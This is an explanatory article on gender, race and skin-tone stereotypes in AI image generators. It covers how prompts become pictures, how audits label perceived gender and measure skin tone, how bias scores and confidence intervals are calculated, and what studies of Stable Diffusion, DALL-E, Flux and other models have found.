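# Gender and identity stereotypes in AI image generators, and how prompt wording changes them

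## How a prompt becomes a picture of a person

An image generator, or text-to-image model, makes pictures from written requests called prompts. A user who types "a photo of a doctor" gets a picture of a person who never existed. Realistic generators became available to the public in 2022. By November 2026, people were making 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools alone, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

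A neutral prompt, such as "a photo of a doctor", asks for a person without naming a gender, race, age or other identity. The resulting picture still shows someone with an apparent age and skin colour, who will usually look like a man or a woman. A generator's default is what it shows when the prompt leaves an attribute open. Because a generated figure has no gender identity of its own, researchers can record only perceived gender, which is the gender that a viewer or a classifier (a program that sorts images into categories) assigns to the figure.

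### From words to pixels

*Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (Abdulrahman, Poupart and Kothawade, 2026) briefly describes the common design, which has three parts. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, a second network uses those numbers to shape an image out of random noise, and a decoder expands the result into pixels. Many products also use a language model to rewrite the prompt first. Qwen-Image-2.0, a 2026 generator from the Chinese company Alibaba, has all of these parts, and its developers have published how they fit together.

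In that system, the doctor prompt may first pass through a language model that Qwen (2026), the team behind the image model, calls a prompt enhancer. To train it, the team took detailed descriptions of images, removed particulars such as lighting, layout and background until the text resembled a casual user's request, and taught the enhancer to put the detail back. Further training rewarded rewrites that led to attractive pictures that fitted the request. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen-Text-to-Image API Reference*, the manual for programmers, rewriting is on by default. In the manual's example, a fifteen-word request for a cheerful orange cat is rewritten to include a wooden floor, a half-open window and potted plants on the sill. A rewrite of the doctor prompt might well add a white coat and a hospital corridor, and it might also specify the doctor's gender.

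The text then goes to the encoder, itself a language model, which converts it into lists of numbers that reflect each word in its context. The system starts the picture from random noise, like the static on an old television. At each step, the network estimates how to change the noise to bring it closer to an image that fits the prompt, and the system makes part of that change. Engineers train the network by mixing noise into real images and having it predict the difference between the noise and the image. The full version of Qwen-Image-2.0 takes 40 steps, and a faster version takes four. The image stays in a compressed form during these steps, and the decoder then turns it into pixels.

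The doctor's gender emerges along with the jaw, hair and clothes as the model removes the noise, rather than being set in a separate step.

Not all generators work by removing noise. OpenAI's earlier DALL-E models did, but OpenAI (2025) described image generation in GPT-4o as autoregressive, which means that the system builds an image piece by piece, predicting each piece from those before it. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* (2026) reported that OpenAI declined to name the method used in Images 2.0, released in April 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" that can search the web and reason about a basic prompt while producing the final image. Noise removal is therefore how the openly documented models work, but outsiders can't confirm that some of the most popular ones use it. With either method, a generator asked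 for a doctor has to fill in whatever the prompt leaves out about the person.

### Filling in what the prompt left out

A prompt can mention a doctor without describing the person's appearance, but a photograph of the doctor's face has to show it. In *A Friendly Face*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi (2023) call such prompts under-specified and write that the model must "fill in the blanks" with what it has learned from its training data.

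Earlier work suggests two ways for a generator to handle an ambiguous prompt. It could produce an ambiguous picture, such as a doctor seen from behind, or a varied set of pictures that covers the possibilities. When Fraser and colleagues tested three systems in October 2022, ambiguous pictures were rare. At least one of the three people labelling the images found no cue to gender in 6% of those from Midjourney, 6% of those from Stable Diffusion and none from DALL-E 2. These few pictures hid the face, blurred it, turned it away or gave it purple skin. The researchers had asked for portraits, which makes ambiguity less likely, so looser prompts might produce more of it. But most people who ask for a picture of a doctor presumably want to see the doctor's face. The remaining option is variety, which requires more than one picture.

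Rewriting the prompt doesn't remove the problem, since the rewrite can leave the same details unspecified. Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, asked DALL-E 3 for "a successful person" 20 times and looked at the longer prompts that the product wrote from that phrase. A typical one described a tailored suit, a luxury watch and an office above a city skyline. None of the 20 mentioned ethnicity, gender or age, yet all 20 pictures showed someone who appeared white, male and young. Twenty images from a 2024 product are a small sample, but they show that the image model can fill in these traits after the rewrite has added details such as the suit.

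The same thing happens with trees. The generator that Abdulrahman and colleagues tested drew spring blossoms when asked for "a cherry tree in winter", but drew a wintry tree when a rewritten prompt specified bare branches and snow. Cherry trees in photographs are usually in bloom, and the generator followed that pattern even though the original prompt named the season. A prompt for a doctor that doesn't mention gender does even less to keep the generator from following such a pattern.

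### Why the same prompt gives different people

Running the doctor prompt again produces a different doctor because the system starts from different noise. A number called the seed determines that noise. In Alibaba's product, a programmer can set the seed to any whole number from zero to about 2.1 billion, or let the software pick one at random. Reusing a seed keeps the output fairly stable, though Alibaba Cloud warns that it doesn't guarantee an identical picture. Seeds are useful to researchers, who can compare two prompts from the same starting noise with only the wording changed.

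A default is therefore usually a mixture, and you can tell very little about it from one picture. Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026), in *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, asked DALL-E 3 for 64 portraits of "a person" and got 31 women and 33 men. A user who made just one portrait would not have known that the split was nearly even. Small batches can mislead too. If a generator shows women in a quarter of its pictures of doctors, a batch of four will contain no women about a third of the time.

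This is why serious studies generate so many images. For *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025), Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues wrote 3,217 neutral prompts about everyday situations and generated 200 images per prompt with each of five models. About 2.3 million images remained after they discarded those with nobody in them or with several people of different perceived genders.

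Random noise doesn't guarantee a mixture, however. Weinmann and colleagues also asked Stable Diffusion XL, an openly available model, for 64 portraits of "a competent person", and all 64 showed men.

### Stereotypes and two kinds of bias

A stereotype is a widely shared belief that ties a trait to a group of people. The stereotype content model, a well-known account in psychology, sorts these beliefs along two dimensions, warmth and competence. People tend to stereotype women as warmer and men as more competent. An image generator's output can contain the same associations, even though the generator has no beliefs. Researchers can look for them by naming a trait in the prompt and checking which group appears, or by naming a group and checking which traits appear.

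Representational bias is a skew in who appears and how often. For example, the model Weinmann and colleagues tested drew women in 56 of 64 portraits (88%) when the prompt was "person", and in none when "competent" was added. If the standard is an even split, both results are skewed, but in opposite directions, so it makes little sense to ask whether this model "underrepresents women" without giving the prompt.

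Presentational bias is a difference in how groups are portrayed once they appear, such as in pose, dress, age, sexualisation or facial expression. In *The Digital Mirror* (2025), a study of occupational images from the generators DALL-E 3 and Ideogram, 72.9% of the women were smiling, compared with 29.5% of the men. The sample also had a representational skew, with 410 men and 192 women, but balancing those numbers would not have changed the difference in smiling.

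One kind of bias can occur without the other. For part of their study, Weinmann and colleagues named the gender in the prompt and made equal numbers of pictures of men and women, so who appeared was fixed in advance. Almost nobody smiled in Midjourney's pictures. Nearly everyone smiled in the other two systems' pictures, but the women smiled more intensely than the men. *Smiling Women Pitching Down* (2023), an audit of 15,300 DALL-E 2 images of people in 153 occupations, had already made this distinction using the same two terms.

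### Intersectionality

Counting women and then counting Black people can miss Black women altogether. The legal scholar Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, found courts making this mistake. In one case she examined, five Black women sued General Motors over a seniority system that, they argued, perpetuated past discrimination. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and those it hired after 1970 all lost their jobs in a layoff based on seniority. The court considered sex alone and found no discrimination because General Motors had been hiring women for years, although those women were white. It also dismissed the race claim, recommending that the women join a separate race case against the company, and refused to let them combine the two grounds.

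The same thing could happen with an image generator. Suppose an auditor makes 100 pictures of doctors and has decided beforehand that a fair result would be half women and one-fifth Black people.

| Invented count of 100 doctors | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| White | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Women make up half of the 100 doctors in this set and Black people make up a fifth, so an auditor who checked one attribute at a time would pass the generator, but none of the doctors is a Black woman. If half of the 20 Black doctors were women, there would be ten.

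This kind of checking misses what Crenshaw called intersectionality. She argued that Black women's experience is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism", so adding a finding about women to a finding about Black people won't capture it. The same can be true of generated pictures. In all three systems that Fraser and colleagues tested, the word "poor" tended to produce men with darker skin, a pattern that separate counts of men and skin tones would not fully describe.

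In another case Crenshaw discusses, a Black woman sued Hughes Helicopters, and the courts left her to prove her claim with figures on Black women alone. There were so few Black women that the figures could hardly have proved anything. An auditor of images has the same problem with narrow groups. By the standard in the table, a set of 20 doctors should include two Black women, but finding none could easily be chance. The auditor can get a larger sample by generating more images, which the plaintiff had no way to do.

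### Three uses of the word "feminist"

In writing on image generators, "feminist" can refer to a way of interpreting pictures, an aim in designing AI, or the word itself when someone types it into a prompt. Evidence about one of these often doesn't apply to the others.

*Intersectional analysis of visual generative AI* (Jääskeläinen, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) offers a feminist reading of 180 images made with Stable Diffusion XL. The researchers chose prompts about differences in privilege, such as wealth and poverty or citizen and immigrant, and interpreted the images much as a critic would interpret photographs or advertisements. Their approach draws on a tradition in media studies that includes the "male gaze", the idea that images often present women as a man would look at them. They concluded that the model's default person is white, able-bodied and masculine-presenting. This seems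 to conflict with the results of Weinmann and colleagues, who got 56 women in 64 portraits from Stable Diffusion XL with the prompt "person", but the two studies had different prompts and purposes. A close reading of 180 chosen images can show how the model portrays an immigrant or a rich man, but it is not a reliable measure of how often any group appears.

Feminism as a design aim concerns the people who build and govern these systems. *Smiling Women Pitching Down* ends its summary by calling for "feminist interventions" to keep biased pictures from feeding back into the media. Jääskeläinen and colleagues want researchers, companies, artists and policymakers to work out an intersectional feminist approach to design together, with repair for the groups that the images harm. Proposals like these could change the training data, the product or the law, and they don't depend on what a user types.

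A prompt uses feminist wording when it invokes feminism by name or asks for a feminist depiction, as in "a feminist photo of a doctor". The encoder processes "feminist" like any other word. Depending on what the model learned to associate with it, the word might produce more women, the same doctor holding a protest sign, or no visible change. The effect of "intersectional" is similarly hard to predict, because "an intersectional photo of a doctor" doesn't specify who the doctor is. A prompt can combine identities without the term by naming them, as in "a Black woman doctor".

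## How the people in generated images are counted and scored

To judge whether a generator draws too few women as doctors, researchers first have to decide which of the pictured doctors are women. They label the people using human raters, face classifiers, or larger AI models that relate pictures to text. They then turn the labels into a score and compare it with some idea of what the mix should be. Each of these choices affects the result, and the choice of classifier alone can change it by more than 20 percentage points.

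### Human raters

For *How well can Text-to-Image Generative Models understand Ethical Natural Language Interventions?* (2022), Bansal, Yin and colleagues used a typical procedure. They paid three people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label each picture. The raters first decided whether the picture showed a person and fitted the prompt. They then chose man or woman and light or dark skin, or answered "Can't judge", and the majority answer became the label. The raters came from the US and the UK, and people elsewhere might read the same face or clothes differently.

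Raw agreement between raters can be misleading because some of it happens by chance. If two people each call 90% of pictures "man" at random, they will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, so random labelling scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. In Kolli, Emami and colleagues (2026), *ContextBias*, three students labelled 1,200 pictures of people at work and reached an average kappa of 0.91. That average covers clothing, tools and camera angle as well as gender. The students also judged how common each feature was in a set of ten pictures, so the result doesn't show how well they agreed on the gender of any one person.

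Agreement among viewers is the closest thing to a correct answer about a generated figure's gender, but human raters are expensive. Bansal and colleagues could afford human labels for only two of their 25 professions, and labeling millions of pictures by hand is impractical.

### Face classifiers

Researchers often use DeepFace and FairFace, two classifiers that find the face in a picture and label it. In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026), Doh, Gulati and colleagues tested both on 26,400 faces they generated with two versions of Stable Diffusion, naming the gender and race in every prompt. They cropped out the clothing and background first, and counted a gender label as correct if it matched the prompt.

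The first two columns of numbers below are their results for faces whose prompts had no added adjective such as "happy". The last column is a calculation of what an auditor would report if exactly half of the people pictured were women.

| Classifier and generator | Women labelled correctly | Men labelled correctly | Reported share of women when the true share is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFace, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 51.1% | 99.6% | 26% |
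| DeepFace, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 76.5% | 100% | 38% |
| FairFace, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 96.8% | 98.9% | 49% |
| FairFace, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 99.8% | 100% | 50% |

DeepFace's errors are nearly all women labelled as men, so they don't cancel out, and a set of pictures with equal numbers of men and women can look heavily male. Its accuracy was lowest for Black women, at 32.5% on pictures from the older generator, compared with 95.5% for FairFace. An audit that used DeepFace could therefore report a shortage of Black women that came largely from mislabelling. The generator may have caused some of these errors by drawing a man when asked for a woman, but FairFace's results on the same pictures suggest that this was rare.

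Facial expression also affects automated gender labels. DeepFace correctly labelled 68.7% of the "happy" women from Stable Diffusion 2.1 but only 11.3% of the "unhappy" ones. This can seriously distort comparisons between prompts, because a phrase that only made the figures smile less would appear to reduce the number of women.

Newer generated images seem to be easier for classifiers to label. In *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026) tested classifiers on 1,832 faces generated from prompts such as "a group of three Black women". FairFace got 99.7% of genders and 95.7% of races right, while DeepFace got 92.7% of genders and 87.7% of races right. The test was fairly easy, because every prompt stated the group and the researchers left out categories that classifiers often confuse, such as Middle Eastern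 and Latino. The averages also don't show how the errors were distributed across groups. For example, if half of the faces were women and DeepFace got every man right, 92.7% overall would mean about 85% for women.

It is hard to say how much classifier error affects published results. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) used DeepFace on 8,000 pictures from four versions of Stable Diffusion and reported that 76.4% showed men. They argue that only a classifier error of "implausible magnitude" could explain this result. Yet the error that Doh and colleagues measured on Stable Diffusion 2.1 would make an even split look like 74% men. However, one of the two researchers behind *Newer Is Not Fairer* checked 50 of its pictures by eye and agreed with DeepFace on 48, which suggests a much lower error rate on this set. The male majority is probably real, but its size is less certain because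 one person did all the checking and a sample of 50 would contain only about a dozen figures that DeepFace had labelled as women.

An auditor who knows the error rates can correct for them. If *a* is the fraction of women labelled correctly and *b* the fraction of men, then:

true share of women = (reported share − (1 − *b*)) ÷ (*a* + *b* − 1)

Applying the correction to 26%, using the rates in the table's first row, gives roughly 50%. *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (2023) develops a fuller version of this correction, called CLEAM, which also gives a range for the corrected share. But any correction depends on accurate error rates, and one adjective changed DeepFace's rate for women by 57 points.

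### CLIP and vision-language judges

CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, can score how well a sentence fits a picture. Bansal and colleagues compared each image with three sentences, describing a person who looks like a man, a person who looks like a woman, and a person of uncertain gender, and used the best match as the label. CLIP's labels matched those of their human raters 78% to 85% of the time on gender and 67% to 78% of the time on skin colour. The researchers judged the match on skin colour too low and used CLIP only for gender.

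In Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön's test, by contrast, CLIP got 99.9% of genders right. The tasks were quite different, because the 2022 pictures came from early generators and the raters were judging figures whose gender the prompts hadn't specified. CLIP's accuracy on clear faces whose gender the prompt specified is a poor guide to its accuracy on the ambiguous faces that a neutral prompt can produce.

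A vision-language judge is a model that takes a picture and answers questions about it in words. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) used one of the simpler setups, asking the model BLIP-2 a single question about perceived gender. Kolli and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini record 30 attributes of each picture, including clothing, tools and lighting, and allowed it to answer "unknown". Its agreement with the human consensus, measured by kappa, was 0.82, somewhat below the 0.91 between people.

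These judges can record far more than a face classifier, but they also process the whole scene. Kolli and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5-mini's own associations with occupations may influence its answers. If a tool belt led the judge to label a figure with an ambiguous face as a man, for example, the audit would wrongly attribute the judge's stereotype to the image generator. Cropping to the face avoids this, but it also removes the hair and clothes that human viewers rely on.

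### What a two-way label leaves out

Most of these methods label each figure as a man or a woman, so they either assign a figure that viewers might see as androgynous or nonbinary to one of those groups or exclude it. Bansal and colleagues left out pictures that their raters couldn't judge. The automated pipeline in *BiasIG* (2026) discards a picture if the labelling model repeatedly fails to give a usable answer. For the human-checked pictures in *A Closed-Form Solution*, the researchers generated a replacement whenever raters were unsure or disagreed, and continued until everyone agreed. This makes the labels very clean but hides how often the generator draws someone ambiguous.

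Dropping pictures can also distort a comparison between prompts. When Bansal and colleagues added wording about equality to the prompts, Stable Diffusion often generated several people in one picture, and raters couldn't assign the picture a single gender. The average number of usable pictures per profession fell from 8.5 to 3. The score for the new wording describes only the pictures that were kept, so researchers should report how many they dropped for each prompt.

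Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Gender Presentation Differences in Text-to-Image Models*, argue that nobody should determine a person's gender from appearance alone, and point out that existing classifiers do badly with transgender people. They instead put "a man" or "a woman" in the prompt and count clothes. For each of 15 items, such as a tie, a skirt or boots, they take the difference between how often it appears in the "woman" images and the "man" images, then average the sizes of those differences.

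The objection has less force for generated figures, which can't be misgendered in the way a person can, although people who work with the labels still learn from them that there are two kinds of face. Specifying gender in the prompt is useful in any case, because it lets researchers measure presentational bias without a gender classifier. It doesn't let them measure representational bias, because images generated from a prompt that says "a woman" don't show who would have appeared by default.

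### Measuring skin tone

Racial labels depend on how a classifier's designers defined the categories, so some researchers measure skin colour instead. The Fitzpatrick scale, which has six types, began as a way to describe how skin reacts to sunlight, mainly in white populations, and it represents darker skin poorly. The newer Monk scale has ten tones and covers the range more evenly. Racial labels and skin tone can lead to different conclusions about the same images. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) tested two commercial generators, and DeepFace labelled about 96% of Google's figures and 97% of OpenAI's as white. For the prompt "a person", however, the average Monk tone was 5.1 for Google and 3.5 for OpenAI, with higher numbers meaning darker skin.

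Skin tone is hard to measure from an image because the colour of skin in a photo, or in a generated imitation of one, depends on the lighting. According to *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026), a person with the darkest Monk tone, 10, can look like a 3 under intense light. Warm, film-like lighting also changes the measured colour, and generators often use it.

Balestri tried to remove these effects with software. It evened out the contrast, estimated the colour of the light from the brightest part of the background, and adjusted the whole picture accordingly. It then masked out the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and lips, sorted the remaining skin pixels into four groups by colour, averaged the largest groups, and found the nearest reference colour on each scale. Make-up still affected the measurements. The women in his pictures measured darker than the men, and he suspects that blush and contouring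 account for part of the difference.

Even the reference colours for skin tone are uncertain. *A Lightweight Differentiable Method for Real-Time Skin Rendering and Digitization* (2026) notes that the Monk colours were defined without calibrated lighting. When its researchers photographed 45 people under controlled light, the computed tones often differed from the ones people had chosen for themselves. Vision-language models don't solve the problem, since *TrueSkin* (2025) found that they have considerable trouble with skin tone when the lighting is complex. A single light-to-dark number also misses hue, so it can't distinguish redder skin from yellower skin that is equally dark. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) concentrates on hue for this reason.

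Someone could measure a photographed person's skin in daylight, but a generated figure has no skin tone apart from the picture. Its "corrected" skin tone is therefore an estimate of what a viewer would judge the tone to be.

### Turning labels into scores

The simplest measure is the share of women, which is the number of women divided by the number of figures with a gender label. Subtracting the share of women in the actual workforce gives the workforce gap. For example, Gupta and Brown report that women were 31% of the hair stylists drawn by Stable Diffusion XL and 92% of those in US labour statistics, a gap of −61 percentage points.

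To summarise several prompts at once, Bansal and colleagues use a diversity score:

diversity score = sum over prompts of |men − women| ÷ total number of labelled people

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts, not which gender is ahead. Despite the name, a lower score means more diversity. A score of 0 means an even split for every prompt, and 1 means each prompt produced only one gender.

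| Prompt | Men | Women | Share of women | Size of difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police officer | 8 | 1 | 11% | 7 |
| Doctor | 6 | 3 | 33% | 3 |
| Total | 14 | 4 | 22% | 10 |

The score is 10 ÷ 18, or 0.56. Bansal and colleagues also calculate a signed score for each prompt, (men − women) ÷ (men + women), to show the direction of a skew. Here the signed score is 0.78 for police officers and 0.33 for doctors. A negative score would mean more women than men.

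If one job produces nine men and another produces nine women, the pooled share of women is 50%, but the diversity score is (9 + 9) ÷ 18 = 1, the worst possible. Pooling also makes the skew look milder in Balestri's data. DeepFace labelled 61.5% of the figures across all 3,200 pictures as women, but the share was 93.7% for Google's generator and 29.4% for OpenAI's. Treating the two generators as two prompts gives a diversity score of 0.64, compared with 0.23 for the pooled counts.

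With more than two groups, researchers often use normalised entropy, which measures how evenly people are spread among *k* categories:

normalised entropy = −(sum of *p* × log *p*) ÷ log *k*

Here *p* is each group's share. The result is 1 when all groups have equal shares and 0 when everyone belongs to one group. *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) used FairFace to sort faces into White, Black, Asian and Indian. For English prompts, the shares give an entropy of 0.94 for DALL-E 3, where 43% of faces were White, and 0.38 for FLUX.1-dev, where 87% were. The measure doesn't identify the dominant group, so a generator that drew 87% Black faces and split the rest the same way would also score 0.38. The score also falls only slightly when shares are moderately unequal. The six men and three women above score 0.92, close to the maximum, although there are twice as many men as women.

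Pooling images across jobs can reverse a finding. Kolli and colleagues measured concentration as one minus normalised entropy, so higher scores mean less variety. They compared plain prompts for a job with prompts that put the worker in an unrelated setting. When they pooled all the jobs, concentration across the attributes rose from 0.45 to 0.50. When they scored each job separately and averaged the results, it fell from 0.72 to 0.69. Both results are correct, because the unrelated settings made different jobs look more alike without making the images of each job more uniform on average.

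### How much of a score is luck

If a generator draws two women in nine pictures, the observed share is 22%, but the next nine pictures might well contain five. A 95% Wilson interval is a standard way to show the range of underlying shares that fit such a count. With *n* pictures and an observed share *p*, its ends are:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), where *z* = 1.96

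If two of nine pictures show women, the 95% confidence interval for the share of women is about 6% to 55%, so the generator might draw women rarely for this prompt or about half the time. With 100 pictures and a share near 50%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, and halving it takes four times as many pictures.

Scores that ignore direction also have a problem with small samples, because chance can only raise them. A generator that drew men and women with equal probability would average a diversity score of about 0.27 on sets of nine pictures and 0.08 on sets of 100. Comparing scores from studies of different sizes is therefore risky.

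Small samples may also have inflated the scores in *BAFIS*. Klassert and colleagues measured how far each occupation was from equal shares, and DALL-E 3 did best, with an average deviation of 0.195, equivalent to a split of about 70 to 30. But they made only four pictures per prompt. If they scored each set of four separately, a generator with no skew would average 0.19 by chance. Their baseline for random variation used a much smaller spread than four pictures would produce.

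None of these intervals accounts for labelling errors. Generating a million pictures would shrink the margin of error to almost nothing, but DeepFace's labels would be no more accurate. More pictures of the same 20 jobs also provide little information about other jobs. Kolli and colleagues accounted for their choice of jobs in their interval by repeatedly resampling whole jobs instead of individual pictures.

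### What the pictures ought to match

To judge whether the share of women in generated images shows bias, an auditor must compare it with a reference distribution, the mix of people treated as the standard. Auditors usually choose either equal shares (parity) or workforce statistics. This choice can affect the result more than the generator's output does. In Gupta and Brown's study, women made up at most 20% of the cleaners generated by any version of Stable Diffusion. Two categories in the US statistics could match the word "cleaner", and the measured bias differs greatly depending on which one the auditor uses.

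| Reference | Women in the reference | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Janitors and building cleaners | 29% | −9 |
| Both categories combined, as Gupta and Brown weighted them | 46% | −26 |
| Parity | 50% | −30 |
| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | 89% | −69 |

Parity, meaning an equal share for each group, is easy to apply because it needs no outside data. It also works for prompts like "a successful person", which labour statistics don't cover, and avoids reproducing past exclusion from jobs. But an even split of male and female nurses would misinform readers about nursing in the US, where 87% of nurses are women. The survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) criticizes audits for often adopting parity without a well-justified reason. For race, the target also depends on the number of categories, since each group's equal share is 25% with four categories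 and 14% with seven.

Workforce statistics are a suitable benchmark when the concern is that pictures give people a false idea of the world. They also let an auditor test for amplification, where a generator exaggerates a skew that already exists in the workforce. But a generator that matched the statistics perfectly would still show very few women as mechanics, and a child looking at those pictures might conclude that the job is for men. The auditor must also choose which country's workforce to use. Gupta and Brown found that all four generators they tested showed fewer women than the US figures, by 20 to 31 percentage points on average. Klassert and colleagues found no amplification relative to German statistics, though both studies included Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The choice of country may not fully explain the difference, because the German comparison used broad sectors, and a sector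 average can hide opposite skews in the jobs within it.

For a prompt such as "a person", the world's population is a more natural standard than any workforce. About half of the world's people are female, and most are not white, so Balestri's 96% is far off by any plausible count. The standard is harder to apply in detail, because no census sorts the world into FairFace's categories or Monk's tones, and a representative sample would include many children, whom few users expect when they ask for a person. It is also little help in scoring images of doctors or judges.

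The last possible baseline is the training data. If women make up 30% of the doctors in a generator's training images but only 10% of the doctors it generates, the generator has amplified the skew, and better data alone may not fix it. This comparison is useful for diagnosis, but it is a weak standard of fairness because a generator that matches skewed data still produces skewed images. Outsiders often can't make the comparison. Stability AI, for example, hasn't disclosed what data it used to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

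Klassert and colleagues also asked people to judge bias. Visitors to their website saw pictures from two generators side by side and voted on which set was less biased relative to societal expectations. DALL-E 3 ranked first overall, as it had when scored by distance from equal shares, but Midjourney was slightly ahead for English prompts. That lead could easily be chance, because the 251 English comparisons were spread over five generators. The votes also don't settle which reference distribution to use, since each voter applies their own. If a study publishes its counts for every prompt, readers can at least compare them with the distribution they prefer.

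## Who appears when the prompt names no gender or identity

Early audits of image generators mostly used prompts about people at work, because official statistics record how many women do each job. For *Stable Bias* (2023), Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues generated portraits for 146 professions with DALL-E 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion. To avoid sorting faces by gender, they had another model caption each picture and counted the captions that mentioned a woman or a man. Women made up 38% of these mentions for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 33% for Stable Diffusion 2 and 20% for DALL-E 2. Women's average share of the US workforce in the same professions was 47%.

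Luccioni and colleagues also sorted the professions into five bands by their real share of women, then measured what share of the pictures in each band resembled those generated with "woman" in the prompt. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, this share was close to women's real share of jobs in the most male band (8.5% of pictures, 7.5% of workers) and the most female band (83% of pictures, 87% of workers). In the middle band, women hold 47% of the jobs, but only 32% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures and 6% of DALL-E 2's resembled the "woman" images. Resemblance is a looser measure than a count of women, but a gap that large is hard to explain by the method.

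Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues reported in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022) that Stable Diffusion exaggerated real disparities. The models tested then are now old, but researchers still build tests of stereotyped defaults, such as *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026). Recent audits also cover much more than the workplace.

### Everyday scenes

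Jobs are only a small part of what people want pictures of, so Girrbach and colleagues used 3,217 prompts covering 1,405 activities that US crowdworkers said they had done recently, 737 places and 500 common objects, along with 575 occupations for comparison. A typical prompt described "a person" baking or at the hospital. The researchers also replaced "a person" with "someone", "an individual", "a friend" and "a colleague", and made 40 images with each wording. They used five open models, two from the Flux family and three from the Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 series.

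Software cut each person out of the picture before a vision-language model assigned a gender, which reduced the setting's influence on the label. The model agreed with human labels on 228 of 229 test images, so classifier error is a much smaller concern here than in audits that rely on DeepFace. Some generated figures may still be harder to label than the test images.

These are the average shares of women across the five models for some of the groups of prompts:

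| Scene | Women |
|---|---|
| Nursing jobs | 96% |
| Baby care | 88% |
| Laundry | 68% |
| Washing dishes | 66% |
| Teaching | 63% |
| Vacuuming and cleaning | 56% |
| Job interviews | 41% |
| General work activities | 34% |
| Making money, or worrying about it | 24% |
| Mowing the lawn | 15% |
| Computer gaming | 9% |
| Car maintenance | 8% |
| Construction jobs | 1% |

The models reproduce familiar stereotypes, some more strongly than others. They show women doing indoor chores at most about twice as often as men, but the people they show with cars or on building sites are almost all men. Care is the main area where they show almost only women.

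Prompts that named only a place produced far more men than women. Women were the majority in only a few groups of places, including schools (68%) and childcare settings (60%), and they made up 7% of the people in car-related places. Most office settings also had more men. Objects had a weaker influence. Women made up around 40% of the people shown for a typical object, with much higher shares for jewellery and clothing and much lower shares for metal objects.

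The models might produce this pattern by exaggerating whatever gender association a scene already has, or by adding men everywhere. Girrbach and colleagues' workforce comparison helps distinguish between these explanations. For the 365 occupations with US workforce figures, they checked whether the models increased or reduced the majority gender's share. The table restates their results as percentages of the mostly male jobs and of the mostly female jobs.

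| Model | Mostly male jobs that became more male | Mostly female jobs that became more female |
|---|---|---|
| Flux | 86% | 61% |
| Flux-Schnell | 88% | 63% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 85% | 53% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 79% | 42% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 82% | 41% |

The figures suggest that the models both exaggerate existing majorities and add men. Exaggeration alone would put both columns close to 100%, and adding men alone would put the second column close to zero, but the real figures lie in between. In mostly male jobs both tendencies raise the share of men, while in mostly female jobs they partly cancel out.

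Models can still overrepresent women in individual jobs. About 40% of US dentists are women, yet three of the five models drew mostly women for "dentist". The comparison also counts a job as "more male" even if the change is small, so it can't show how large the typical distortion is.

All of these results exclude images that showed men and women together, which were among the roughly 29% that the researchers discarded. If a model often produced a mixed group for "a person at the office", the results would not reflect it.

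### Four generations of Stable Diffusion

Gupta and Brown tested whether newer image generators are less stereotyped, using ten occupations historically dominated by men and ten historically dominated by women. They wrote five neutral prompts for each occupation and made 20 images per prompt with each of four versions of Stable Diffusion. DeepFace classified 76.4% of the 8,000 pictures as showing men, including 57.6% of the pictures for the historically female jobs.

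The next table breaks this down by version. Gupta and Brown report the overall shares and the last column. The remaining figures, including the entire bottom row, come either from their text or from a calculation based on their averages.

| Version | Men in all 20 jobs | Men in historically male jobs | Men in historically female jobs | Average distance from an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77% | 94% | 60% | 28.9 points |
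| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77% | 96% | 59% | 31.5 points |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 81% | 97% | 66% | 32.5 points |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70% | 95% | 45% | 29.1 points |
| US workforce | 50% | 80% | 19% | 31.0 points |

The models get worse up to Stable Diffusion XL and then end up better than they started, when measured by the share of men. The last version is no better than the first when measured by distance from an even split. However, this distance measure ignores whether men or women are the majority, and the real US workforce scores as more stereotyped on it than two of the four generators, which is a good reason not to rely on it alone.

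Nearly all of the improvement comes from the historically female jobs. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium drew many more women as teachers and social workers than its predecessors did, but the historically male jobs stayed at 94% to 97% men throughout. The share of men among pilots rose from between 80% and 88% in the earlier versions to 98%. As a result, the gap between the two groups of jobs grew from 34 percentage points in the oldest model to 50 in the newest, closer to the 61-point gap in the workforce. This is progress toward matching the workforce, but someone who wants an even split in every job could reasonably say that there has been very little.

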